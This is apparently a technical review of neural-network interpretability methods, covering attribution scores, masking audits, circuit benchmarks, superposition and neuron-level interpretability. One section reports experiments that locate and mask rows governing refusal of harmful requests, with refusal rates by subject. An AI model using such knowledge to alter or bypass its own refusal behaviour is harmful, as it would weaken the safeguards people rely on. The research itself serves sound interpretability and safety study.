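$$R_i=\sum_j\frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_k z_{kj}}\,R_j$$

In LRP, a unit that supplies 30 per cent of another unit's input gets 30 per cent of that unit's relevance, and total relevance stays the same from layer to layer. In the network with three neurons, the output of 1.1 splits into 1.0 for the first term and 0.1 for c. The first term's share then splits equally between a and b, so LRP detects both neurons, which testing one neuron at a time misses.

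The rule assigns very large relevances when contributions nearly cancel. If two units contribute 10 and −9, their sum is 1, so they receive 10 and −9 times the relevance of the unit they feed. Practical versions change the rule to limit this. The audit used AttnLRP, a version that also has rules for attention. It needs a single backward pass, so it takes much less compute than 16 steps of integrated gradients.

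The researchers computed the scores on 128 short passages from Wikipedia and measured perplexity on other passages. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B, whose perplexity was 10.6 with nothing masked. Stability is the correlation between the rankings obtained from 8 and from 128 passages, where 1 means the same order:

| Score | Stability | Perplexity, lowest 30% masked | Perplexity, highest 30% masked | Difference in log-perplexity |
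|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus | 0.945 | 66 | 1,540,000 | 10.1 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.965 | 98 | 1,400,000 | 9.6 |
| LRP | 0.913 | 830 | 8,320,000 | 9.2 |
| Mean activation | 0.994 | 139,874 | 930,749 | 1.9 |
| Row-summed Wanda | 0.9998 | 360,083 | 976,078 | 1.0 |
| Random | – | 762,286 | 645,432 | −0.2 |
| Magnitude | – | 1,050,000 | 2,030,000 | 0.7 |

The first three scores are far better than the others at finding rows the model can do without. Still, switching off the lowest-ranked 30 per cent harms performance whichever score is used. With the consensus mask, average accuracy on eight tests fell from 67.1 to 39.2 per cent, compared with 31.6 per cent for a randomly masked model.

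The three rankings differ when fewer rows are masked. With the lowest-ranked 10 per cent masked in Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy was 58.4 per cent for integrated gradients and 58.0 per cent for the consensus, but only 32.5 per cent for LRP, about the same as for random rows (31.3 per cent). Eswar and colleagues count LRP among the successful methods, and it did keep accuracy at 55.3 per cent in Qwen3-8B under the same conditions. In Llama-3.1-8B, however, the tenth of rows that LRP ranked lowest included some that the model needed.

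The most stable rankings were among the worst. Row-summed Wanda is stable because it depends heavily on the weights, which are the same for every text. Ranking rows by their position in the file would be perfectly stable but meaningless. A stability check like the one Cavus and colleagues applied to hallucination neurons can therefore expose an unreliable search, but passing it does not show that the ranking is right.

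### Problems with the perplexity gap

Eswar and colleagues score each ranking by its "validity gap", the perplexity with the highest-ranked rows masked minus the perplexity with the lowest-ranked rows masked. This is a poor measure because it mostly reflects the damage done by masking the highest-ranked rows. In Llama-3.1-8B, LRP has by far the largest gap, 8.3 million against 1.5 million for the consensus, even though masking its lowest-ranked rows left perplexity at 830, against 66 for the consensus.

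Perplexities this high are also a poor measure of damage. For Llama 3, guessing uniformly among all tokens would give a perplexity of about 128,000, and values above that only reflect how confidently a ruined model predicts the wrong tokens. Mean activation has a gap of 790,875 and would appear to pass, but masking its lowest-ranked rows already made the model worse than uniform guessing.

A random ranking should have a gap near zero, and the researchers say it does. They report random gaps of −116,854 in Llama-3.1-8B, +47,930 in Llama-3.2-3B and −3.0 billion in Gemma-3-12B. In Llama-3.2-3B, the random gap is more than a third of LRP's.

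The last column of the table uses logarithms instead, which is the same as comparing the model's average loss. The random ranking then scores close to zero in Llama-3.1-8B, and the other scores are in a sensible order. But in Gemma-3-12B the random ranking still scores −3.1, so using logarithms doesn't fully fix the comparison when both models are badly damaged.

Smaller masks avoid some of this, but chance still affects the results. In Llama-3.1-8B, masking the 5 per cent of rows at one end of the random ranking gave a perplexity of 5,647, and masking the 5 per cent at the other end gave 101. A likely reason is that the first mask happened to include more of the model's few critical units. A few misplaced rows could make an otherwise good ranking look poor. Repeating the audit with the known critical units protected would show whether this happened to the mean-activation ranking.

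Which ranking does less damage can depend on the size of the mask. In Gemma-3-12B, masking the lowest 10 per cent by mean activation or row-summed Wanda left perplexity unchanged at 19.0, while the consensus mask raised it to 46.1. At 15 per cent, perplexity was 680 for mean activation and 15,100 for row-summed Wanda, but only 60.2 for the consensus mask. One possible explanation is that this model also processes images. If the ranking included rows used only for images, activation-based scores could place them at the bottom, and removing them would not affect a test on text.

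The failure of row-summed Wanda is also no evidence against the original method. The original scores single weights and compares each weight only with others in the same row, so it does not rank rows. The audit's version sums the scores in each row and compares rows from different matrices, where typical score sizes may differ for reasons unrelated to importance.

The same pooling may also have weakened the ranking by mean activation. Siam and colleagues also used activations to choose neurons, but they removed the same number from every layer, and their choices did better than random ones at every size.

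### The right rows or just the right layers

A ranking can do well simply by taking more rows from layers that can spare them. To test this, Eswar and colleagues kept the number of rows that a method masked in each layer but chose the rows at random. With the lowest 30 per cent masked in Llama-3.1-8B, perplexity compared as follows:

| Method | Its own rows | Random rows, same number per layer |
|---|---|---|
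| Integrated gradients | 98 | 1,301 |
| LRP | 830 | 459 |

Both controls are far below the 762,286 for rows chosen at random from the whole model, so much of the benefit came from how the rows were distributed over layers. Within layers, the integrated gradients ranking was also much better than random selection, but the LRP ranking did more damage than picking random rows in the same proportions. The paper compares both controls only with the consensus score of 66, which hides this result.

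The second half of the audit asks whether a ranking can find the rows behind a particular behaviour. The researchers looked for rows whose removal makes a model refuse harmful requests. They scored each row by how much it favoured openings such as "Sure" over openings such as "Unfortunately", and compared harmful requests with matched harmless ones. They also subtracted a penalty for rows that the model needs for ordinary text. They then set the top-ranked rows to zero and counted refusals. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B with LRP:

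| Subject of the requests | Rows masked (%) | Refused, LRP's rows (%) | Refused, random rows from the same layers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 2 | 81.4 | 27.4 |
| Crime | 2 | 92.6 | 26.4 |
| Adult content | 1 | 49.8 | 4.3 |
| Medical | 10 | 76.8 | 0.3 |
| Legal | 10 | 56.0 | 0.5 |

Here the choice of rows clearly matters, and LRP succeeds at a task quite different from the one it failed. The medical and legal results are the least convincing, even though the medical gap is the widest. Masking a tenth of the rows cut the model's score on school maths problems to zero, and a model that writes nonsense after random masking will not refuse either.

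The hate and crime masks did less general damage, but accuracy on the maths problems still fell by 22 to 34 points. The masks also raised the refusal rate from 30 per cent to between 57 and 88 per cent on a test made of requests that only look harmful.

Integrated gradients also found rows whose removal produced refusals, but they were mostly different rows. The top 1 per cent under the two methods had a Jaccard similarity of 3 to 6 per cent in every model and subject, compared with 0.5 per cent expected by chance. (The paper takes this to mean that 3 to 6 of every 100 top-ranked rows are shared. Since Jaccard similarity divides by the size of both sets combined, the right figure is about 6 to 11.)

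The researchers conclude that refusal is spread over a redundant set of rows, so many different masks can produce it. But the two masks could act on different mechanisms. To comply with a harmful request, a model has to understand it, treat it as acceptable and begin an answer, and disrupting any of these steps might cause a refusal. Either way, neither mask's rows can be the only place in the model that controls refusal.

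### Zero, the mean or a range of values

All the masks in the audit set rows to zero. A different replacement value can change the ranking. For example, a neuron that always outputs 5 may look vital if its activation is set to zero, but irrelevant if it is set to its mean, which is also 5.

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Emotion and Rhetoric Neurons in LLM?*, looked for neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that respond to one of six emotions or four rhetorical devices, such as sarcasm, and selected 1 per cent of the neurons. Setting these to zero, which was expected to lower accuracy, raised it in eight of the ten categories, by as much as 10.7 points for humour, and lowered it only for surprise and sarcasm.

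They also tried what they call mean substitution, which raised accuracy in seven categories. They replaced each activation with the average of the other neurons in its layer, whereas the usual method uses the neuron's own average. The replacement may be a value the neuron never takes.

The researchers attribute these results to a flaw in standard masking and suggest that other neurons compensate. Compensation could explain why accuracy did not fall, but it would not by itself explain a rise. The masked neurons may respond to an emotion without helping the model to name it, or they may bias the model's answers.

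The selection formula could also be at fault. It favours neurons with low entropy, meaning their activity is concentrated on few categories. As printed, it also favours neurons that are hardly ever active. A neuron that is active on half the tokens for one emotion and never for the other five gets a value of 0.35. One that is active on a thousandth of the tokens for all six gets 0.04, so it would be ranked first.

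Their own "adaptive" mask lowered accuracy in all ten categories, by 4.3 to 14.3 points. But it uses a different set of neurons, the 10 per cent whose activations differ most between the target category and other text, and turns them down instead of off. If accuracy on a development set does not fall, the method adjusts the selection and strengthens the mask, so a fall on new data is unsurprising, and almost any large set of neurons might produce one. Without a comparison with random neurons adjusted in the same way, the result cannot confirm what the original 1 per cent do.

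A mask can also act only on some of a neuron's values. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, treat the coordinates of a layer's output as neurons and observe that the same neuron often has different typical values for different concepts. For each concept, they calculate the neuron's mean μ and standard deviation σ, and set the neuron to zero only when its value falls in this range:

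$$[\,\mu-2.5\,\sigma,\;\mu+2.5\,\sigma\,]$$

They tested this on Llama-3.2-3B with news stories in four categories. They masked the 30 per cent of neurons that were most active for one category, with these results:

| Mask | Accuracy, target category (%) | Accuracy, other categories (%) | Perplexity on Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | 7.0 |
| Whole neurons | 6.6 | 34.0 | 12.8 |
| Ranges only | 6.5 | 51.6 | 8.0 |

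The ranking is the same in both cases, but the range mask does less harm outside the target category, partly because it switches off fewer activations. A random mask on the same number of activations would show how much the ranges themselves contribute. Even with the range mask, the other categories lost almost half their accuracy, so the mask hardly isolates one kind of news.

In the same model, Haider and colleagues found that setting whole neurons to a mean value raised perplexity by 7.4 to 8.8, while setting them to zero raised it by 4.6 to 5.8. In transformers, setting neurons to zero usually raises perplexity more than setting them to a mean value.

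### Keeping only the selected parts

Instead of removing the top of a ranking, one can keep it and mask everything else. Researchers who study circuits, the networks of parts and connections that carry out a task, usually test their results this way. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, built a benchmark for such methods. They measure how faithful a circuit C is to the whole model N with this ratio:

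$$f=\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(N)-m(\varnothing)}$$

Here m is the model's preference for the right answer over a particular wrong one, and ∅ is the model with every part masked. If the preference is 4 in the whole model, −1 with everything masked and 3 with only the circuit left, f is 4/5, or 0.8. The benchmark measures f for circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1 to 100 per cent of the connections, and calculates the area between the curve and 1. An area of 0 is best. Using many sizes prevents a method from scoring well just because it does well at one size.

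Mueller and colleagues included random circuits for comparison. They also trained a small model to use a known circuit, so that they could check how often a method ranked a true connection above a false one. The table shows some of the results for completing a sentence with the right person's name. Lower is better in the first four columns and higher is better in the last:

| How connections were ranked | GPT-2 small | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.1 8B | Known circuit |
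|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| Similarity between outputs and inputs | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| Replacing each connection in turn | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | – | 0.28 |
| Gradient estimate, mean replacement | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.78 |
| Gradient estimate, values from a contrasting text | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients, values from a contrasting text | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.81 |

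The random row is a baseline for judging the other numbers. Ranking by similarity, which does not test whether a connection affects the answer, did worse than random in Gemma and Llama. Without that baseline, 0.75 might have looked like a modest success.

Replacing connections one at a time measures each one's effect exactly, yet it did much worse than the gradient estimates in Qwen, and worse than random on the known circuit. Mueller and colleagues suggest two reasons. The method is slow, so they ran it on fewer examples, and the effect of removing one connection may not predict the effect of removing many. The second problem also occurs in the network with three neurons.

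The benchmark also shows how the type of mask can favour a method. In the four ordinary models, the gradient estimate worked better with values from a contrasting text than with means, but the final test masks connections with the same kind of values, which favours methods that use them. On the known circuit, where the score does not depend on a mask, the version with means did slightly better.

### Small circuits that work differently

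A circuit can score well on such a test and still misrepresent how the model works. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained models in which most weights are zero, so each neuron has only a few connections. They pruned the models to isolate the part that performs a simple task, and often found neurons that correspond to natural concepts. But pruning selects only for a small part that gives the right answers, and the whole model may produce those answers in another way.

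Two rules can give the same answers on every test sentence. For example, a model should complete "When Anna was late, Tom called" with "her". The whole model may choose the pronoun that matches the first name. If every test sentence names one woman and one man, a pruned circuit could choose the pronoun that doesn't match the second name and still get every answer right. A sentence about Anna and Mary would distinguish the two rules, because the circuit's rule would give "him".

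Normalisation can also make a small circuit look complete. Suppose 50 neurons together add 5 in the direction of the right answer, and the model divides this by 10, the typical size of the vector, to get 0.5. If pruning keeps only five of these neurons, they add 0.5. But if pruning also reduces the typical size of the vector to 1, the result after division is still 0.5. The five neurons then appear to explain the whole answer, even though 50 support it. Keeping the divisor from the unpruned model would prevent this.

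Circuits can misrepresent a computation even without pruning. A cross-layer transcoder is a separate network that learns to reproduce the output of a model's feed-forward blocks, using features that can each affect several later layers. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) tests such transcoders on a small logical model whose computation is known. The transcoders could replace a multi-step chain with a sum of one-step connections and still match the model's behaviour. If the true chain runs from A to B to C, the transcoder may show a direct link from A to C. Someone relying on this circuit would not expect masking B to matter, but in the real model it would break the chain.

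### Four standards of evidence

A claim that certain units are "responsible" for a behaviour can mean at least four things, and each needs its own experiment. The network with three neurons shows how they come apart:

| Standard | Experiment | Result in the three-neuron network |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity | Remove the set and keep everything else | The pair a and b is necessary for most of the output, but neither is necessary alone |
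| Sufficiency | Keep the set and mask everything else | a and c are sufficient, since the output stays at 1.1 |
| Specificity | Remove the set and measure other behaviours too | Unknown until one tests another output |
| Uniqueness | Look for a different set that does the same | a and c are not unique, because b and c work equally well |

Whether a neuron counts as necessary depends on the value that replaces its activations, so a claim of necessity is stronger if it holds with both zero and the mean activation as replacements. Even then, the neuron may be necessary only because the whole model fails without it.

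"Sufficient" has two meanings in this literature. A circuit is sufficient if it can do the task with the rest of the model masked. Eswar and colleagues call a set of rows sufficient if removing it is enough to produce refusals. Their experiment does not show that those rows could produce a behaviour by themselves, and they do not claim that the rows are necessary.

They also call an effect specific if switching off random rows from the same layers does not reproduce it, but the rows that do produce it may still serve other purposes, as the fall in maths scores suggests. A fuller test of specificity must include unrelated tasks and closely related ones, such as answering harmless requests that sound harmful. With only three random controls, as in the refusal experiment, a mask no better than random would still come first one time in four. Luck is unlikely to explain the large gaps there, but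 a smaller effect would need at least 19 controls to bring that chance down to one in 20.

Uniqueness is the hardest property to establish. One can test it by repeating the search with another method or sample of text, or by excluding the units found the first time and searching again. Finding a second set that works equally well disproves uniqueness, as with the two sets of refusal rows. If the searches find no second set, they may still have missed one.

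## Is the single neuron the right unit to look for?

All the searches described so far assume that there are particular neurons, rows or weights to find. In the early 2020s many researchers came to doubt that models represent things in single neurons. If a fact depends on a pattern across thousands of neurons, even a perfect ranking will not single out a small set of them. But in 2026 several groups argued that the field had given up on neurons too early.

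### Three concepts in two neurons

A neuron is polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things. A famous example, in an image-recognition network, responded both to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a pattern of activations instead of its own neuron. Two neurons, for example, can represent three concepts:

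| Concept | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| France | 1 | 0 |
| Tennis | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Violins | −0.5 | −0.87 |

A later part of the network reads a concept by multiplying each of the two activations by the matching number in the concept's pattern and adding the results. On a text about France alone, the reading is 1 for France and −0.5 for each of the others, so the network only has to discard negative readings. On a text about French tennis, the patterns for France and tennis add up to activations of 0.5 and 0.87, and the reading for each of the two concepts is only 0.5. Superposition therefore works best when few concepts are active at once.

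Suppose a researcher masks neuron 2. France is unaffected, but tennis and violins both give neuron 1 a value of −0.5, so the network can no longer tell them apart. Someone who tested only tennis might call neuron 2 a tennis neuron.

Large layers have much more room. Two random patterns over D neurons have a typical cosine similarity of 1/√D, which is 0.008 for the 14,336 neurons in a layer of Llama-3.1-8B. If m such concepts are active, the false reading for an absent one is typically:

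$$\text{interference}\approx\sqrt{\frac{m}{D}}$$

With 100 active concepts this is 0.08, which is small enough to ignore, but with 5,000 it is 0.59. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* describes a tiny model that Anthropic trained to represent 400 features with 30 neurons. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a network may also use whole neurons for its most important or frequent concepts and compress only the rest.

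Superposition would make most searches in this field much harder. Suppose a concept's pattern has equal weight on 1,000 neurons. The concept is still compact in the sense that a single number, its reading, measures how strongly it is present. But masking ten of the neurons lowers that number by only 1 per cent, and masking all 1,000 damages every other concept that uses them.

### From neurons to learned features

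Two studies from 2023 made most neurons look uninterpretable. Cammarata recalls both in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. In Anthropic's study of a small one-layer model, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. In a project Cammarata had started at OpenAI, about 1.7 per cent of neurons were interpretable by the most generous measure.

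Researchers turned instead to sparse autoencoders, separate networks that try to undo superposition. A sparse autoencoder takes a vector x from the model, converts it into a much longer list f of feature activations, and rebuilds x from that list:

$$f=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(x-b)+c\big),\qquad \hat x=W_{\mathrm{dec}}f+b$$

Training rewards an accurate copy x̂ and penalises active features, so most features are zero on any one token. An ideal autoencoder trained on the two-neuron network would have three features. Given the activations −0.5 and 0.87, its tennis feature would be 1 and the other two would be 0. A transcoder similarly uses a sparse list of features, but it predicts the output of a whole feed-forward block from the block's input.

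The word "feature" has since broadened. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) applies it to any representation that matches a human concept, including curved surfaces as well as straight directions. Learning features with an autoencoder has a practical drawback, because the autoencoder never reproduces the model's activations perfectly. What it misses is left as an error term that nobody can interpret and that the model may be using.

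### Looking up an athlete's sport

Facts about people seemed a good place to study superposition, because a model benefits from knowing as many as possible and rarely needs two of them at the same token. At Google DeepMind, Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023), in *Fact Finding*, examined how Pythia-2.8B recalls which of three sports an athlete plays. They used 1,500 athletes and prompts such as "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of". The model does this in three stages:

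1. The first two attention layers gather the parts of the name at its last token.
2. The feed-forward blocks in layers 2 to 6 convert the name into a representation of the sport.
3. A few attention heads in the middle and later layers copy the sport to the end of the prompt.

After the second stage the sport is easy to read, because it lies along fixed directions in the residual stream. The researchers wanted to know how the neurons put it there. Their experiments ruled out the simplest hypothesis, that a neuron becomes active only when "Michael" and "Jordan" occur together and then outputs all the facts the model stores about Michael Jordan. They could not trace the lookup to particular neurons or even to one layer, and Nanda reports that cutting the connections between the five blocks breaks it. Their best guess was that the early blocks turn a name into a distinctive but meaningless code,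 which later blocks match to a sport. They call this account messy, and false in its strongest form.

Nanda and colleagues think there may be little more to find. A neuron could correspond to a step in a rule, such as the one for plural verbs. But nothing about the name "Michael Jordan" implies basketball, so a network that has memorised the pairing need not pass through any meaningful intermediate state.

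The direction for basketball is the same for every basketball player, so it encodes the answer but not the fact that a particular player plays basketball. That fact is the link from the player's name to the direction, and the researchers could not break this link down into neurons. A sparse autoencoder trained on the residual stream after layer 6 might recover "basketball" perfectly without explaining the link.

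This is one negative result, for one type of fact in an older model, but it influenced the researchers who obtained it. In a later review of the project, Nanda considered the results fairly negative and recommended other approaches, such as transcoders.

### Circuits made of neurons

Much of the case against neurons rested on comparisons in which circuits made of learned features were smaller than circuits made of neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that these comparisons were unfair in two ways.

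Earlier work compared features with the coordinates of a feed-forward block's output, and each coordinate mixes contributions from all the layer's hidden units. When Arora and colleagues used the hidden units themselves, the circuits were about 100 times smaller.

Second, most earlier work ranked units with integrated gradients. Arora and colleagues used RelP, a relative of layer-wise relevance propagation. It multiplies the change in a neuron's activation between two contrasting sentences by a gradient:

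$$\mathrm{RelP}_i=(a_i-a'_i)\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial a_i}$$

Here m is the model's preference for the right answer over the wrong one. The gradient comes from a simplified copy of the model in which attention weights, normalisation and the curved part of SiLU stay fixed at their values for that sentence. A gated neuron also needs a correction, because its activation is the product of two factors. If the factors are 2 and 3, the activation is 6, but multiplying each factor by its gradient gives 6 for each, or 12 in total. RelP halves the gradients so that the two shares add up to 6.

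The main test was subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. Given "The secretaries near the cars", the model should prefer "have" to "has". The test used four sentence patterns, each with 300 pairs of sentences for finding the circuit and 40 more for testing it. To test whether the circuit was sufficient, the researchers left its neurons unchanged and fixed the others at their mean activations. A perfect circuit would preserve the whole preference, giving a faithfulness of 1. To test whether the circuit was necessary, they fixed its neurons instead and left the others unchanged. If the circuit were perfect, none of the preference would remain, giving a completeness of 0.

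With RelP, circuits of about 200 neurons came close to perfect on both, and circuits made of sparse-autoencoder features were no smaller. With integrated gradients, the neuron circuits were somewhat larger than the feature circuits, even though that method used ten backward passes per example and RelP uses one. The neurons also leave no error term, because their contributions add up exactly to the block's output.

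The figure of 200 counts a neuron separately at each token where it matters. The circuits contain only feed-forward neurons, so attention presumably ran in full throughout, and attention is much of how a subject's number reaches its verb. Agreement is also about the most regular task possible, since the model has to track only one yes-or-no property. Success on this task therefore does not contradict the failure with athletes.

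Arora and colleagues tested something closer to factual recall with questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" For this one, they found 257 neurons with high scores in the instruction-tuned model. They picked out 23 whose automatic descriptions were especially meaningful and sorted them into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Turning a group up or down changed the model's top prediction for every group except "state". When they suppressed the "Texas" group, for example, the model named capitals of other states.

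Changing the activation of one neuron alone in the "say a capital" group switched the model's first choice from the capital to the state on most of 50 questions about state capitals.

The group names make the circuit look tidier than it is. The researchers kept only 23 of the 257 neurons, and they chose the strength of each intervention separately. Of the two "Dallas" neurons, one responds mainly to Houston and the other to various places in Texas. One of the "say Austin" neurons responds to words ending in "un". The 23 neurons mostly make sense for this question, but none of their descriptions links Dallas to Texas or Texas to Austin.

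### Features that turn out to be neurons

Learned features and neurons overlap more than the debate suggests. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) looked for transcoder features whose input and output directions both closely match those of a single neuron. In the late layers of Gemma models, these "neuron features" accounted for 58 per cent of feature activations in the smallest model and 83 per cent in the largest. They were rare in early layers.

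Shabalin and Piotrowski argue that neuron features are the main stable part of what transcoders learn, and perhaps the only one. Their figures support this better for small transcoders. When they trained transcoders with 32,000 features twice, from different random starting points, about 9,800 features appeared both times, and 7,600 of those were neuron features. With a million features, 22,000 appeared both times, but only 10,500 were neuron features, so more than half of the repeatable features in the largest transcoders did not match any single neuron.

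Neurons did badly on fixed two-word phrases. The researchers took 1,500 such phrases, found the unit that best detected each one, and looked at the text that activated it most. The best transcoder feature was active on the right phrase in 75.6 per cent of cases, and the best neuron in almost none. The neurons of a mixture-of-experts model, Gemma 4 26B A4B, reached 20.1 per cent. A full name is a two-word phrase, and the lookup of athletes in Pythia took place in early layers, so the DeepMind team may have picked one of the hardest cases for a neuron-by-neuron account.

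### Does each neuron have one job?

Cammarata, now at the interpretability company Goodfire, makes a much broader claim in an October 2026 essay. He estimates that about 90 per cent of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B have one main job, about 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. A pole is one sign, positive or negative, of a neuron's activation. The neuron that responds positively to "east coast" and negatively to the Pacific Northwest would therefore count as two units with one job each.

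On this view, most apparent polysemanticity comes from neurons that grow by association during training. Cammarata describes one that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports a similar explanation for the cat-and-car neuron, which Cammarata now thinks responds to a V shape that cats' faces and cars share.

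The 90 per cent estimate depends on what counts as one job, as the essay acknowledges. A neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, and one could call that one theme or three. People are also good at finding a theme when they look for one. Giving the raters some fake neurons, made by mixing the top texts of two unrelated real ones, would help to check for this. If the raters found a common theme in many of the fakes too, the estimate would be too high.

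Tigges and colleagues, also at Goodfire, used a less subjective definition in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. They traced which earlier neurons drive a neuron and which later ones use its output, then grouped its activations into "modes" by those connections. Most neurons had a single mode, or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect. Activations on two texts with nothing obvious in common can belong to the same mode if they involve similar connections.

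They then had AI agents write a description of each neuron and tested the descriptions in three ways:

- A second model used the description to tell passages that activate the neuron from random text, and was right 95 per cent of the time.
- A model predicted the neuron's activation token by token, and the researchers put the predictions in place of the real values. At high activations, this repaired 73 per cent of the repairable damage from switching the neuron off.
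- The agents wrote new texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of ten billion tokens.

The first test is easy to pass because random text is rarely about the neuron's subject. For a neuron described as responding to Colorado, passages about Utah would be a better comparison. The second test is much stronger, since a vague description would give poor predictions, but it covers only high activations. Tigges and colleagues report that neurons have most of their effect there, in roughly the top and bottom 3 per cent of their range. Shabalin and Piotrowski saw the same pattern in other models, where neurons were about as easy to interpret as transcoder features at their strongest activations but clearly harder over the full range.

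In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) points out that the results depend on the texts used, and would like to see tests on gibberish, "glitch" tokens that make models behave strangely, jailbreaks, and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself. A description that holds for ordinary web text may fail on those inputs. This matters most for safety, where one wants to anticipate behaviour in untested situations.

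The model that Tigges and colleagues used is another concern. In two other models, inneratom-ai found that the router accounts for much of the selectivity of expert neurons. If the same is true of theirs, their results are weaker evidence about neurons in general. This would not affect the 90 per cent estimate, because Qwen3-32B has no experts. That estimate rests on what Cammarata calls preliminary audits, and inneratom-ai is preparing a labelling study to test it.

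Others doubt that readable neurons would change much. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, estimates that people understand less than 0.01 per cent of how the best models work. His estimate and the 90 per cent figure could both be right, because someone could know what each neuron responds to and still understand very little about how hundreds of thousands of them produce an answer.

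### What a neuron adds

Polysemanticity is usually a claim about what activates a neuron. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked instead at what the neuron contributes. Since a neuron always adds a multiple of the same output vector, it could respond to many unrelated texts and still do the same thing each time.

To read output vectors, they used the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, had introduced to find concepts that a model is ready to put into words. It estimates how a small change at layer ℓ typically affects the final layer, and converts the effect into scores for words:

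$$\text{word scores}=W_U\,\bar J_\ell\,d_i,\qquad \bar J_\ell=\text{average of }\frac{\partial h_{\mathrm{final}}}{\partial h_\ell}$$

Here dᵢ is the neuron's output vector, h is the residual stream and W_U is the matrix that turns the final layer into a raw score for each token. Yu and Ananiadou's score for value neurons leaves out the middle term, so it excludes the effects of later layers. The J-lens includes their average effect, though the average can be unreliable. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, found that some token positions contribute very noisy gradients, and they got better readings mostly by discarding the problematic groups of activations.

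Shone and Dunlap report that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. For example, one neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes "John" both in text about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and in text about who wrote the fourth Gospel. The neuron looks polysemantic when judged by its inputs, and the automatic description of when it activates does not mention John, but its output has a single, simple function. When Shone and Dunlap moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model.

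The 1 per cent may be too low, because the J-lens shows only which words an output vector promotes. Most of the query neurons that Yu and Ananiadou found promoted no recognisable group of words and mattered because they activated other neurons. If a neuron promotes "John" and also sends an unrelated signal to a later layer, the lens could show only the effect on "John".

Neurons chosen by these readings do have practical uses. Shone and Dunlap selected neurons by what activates them and what they contribute, without any training. These neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Adding the neurons' output vectors to the residual stream steered a model about as well as trained methods did.

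Shone and Dunlap found that one usually has to change many neurons before a model gets a fact wrong, and that these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. They conclude that facts are distributed but still readable. Most earlier experiments, including those on degenerate neurons, also indicate that facts are distributed. The claim that they are readable needs a baseline, because many of the neurons active on a prompt about the Gospels will relate to religion whether or not the answer depends on them. A useful baseline would be equally active neurons that turned out not to matter.

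### Readable but not localised

Even if every neuron in a model is interpretable, a fact may not have a small set of neurons to itself. Suppose each neuron stands for one clear concept, such as "basketball", "Chicago" or "the name Michael", and each fact is a combination of five neurons. A hundred neurons have about 75 million such combinations, so a layer could distinguish far more facts than it has neurons without any neuron mixing unrelated concepts. But each neuron would take part in millions of combinations, so masking the five neurons for one fact would disturb many others.

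In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects a well-trained model at full capacity to use superposition in the residual stream but not in its neurons, partly because superposition everywhere would create too much interference and partly because the residual stream needs the compression more. In Llama-3.1-8B, 458,752 neurons write into a stream of 4,096 numbers, or 112 neurons per number. The argument rests mainly on theory and small models, so the prediction still needs to be tested in large ones.

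The "John" and "say a capital" neurons are both easy to interpret, but neither holds a fact of its own. Switching off the "John" neuron to remove the password tool would also weaken the Gospel answer, and the "say a capital" neuron helps answer questions about many different states.

The opposite also happens. The answer "Paris" in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B depended on just three critical units, but those units have no meaning related to France.
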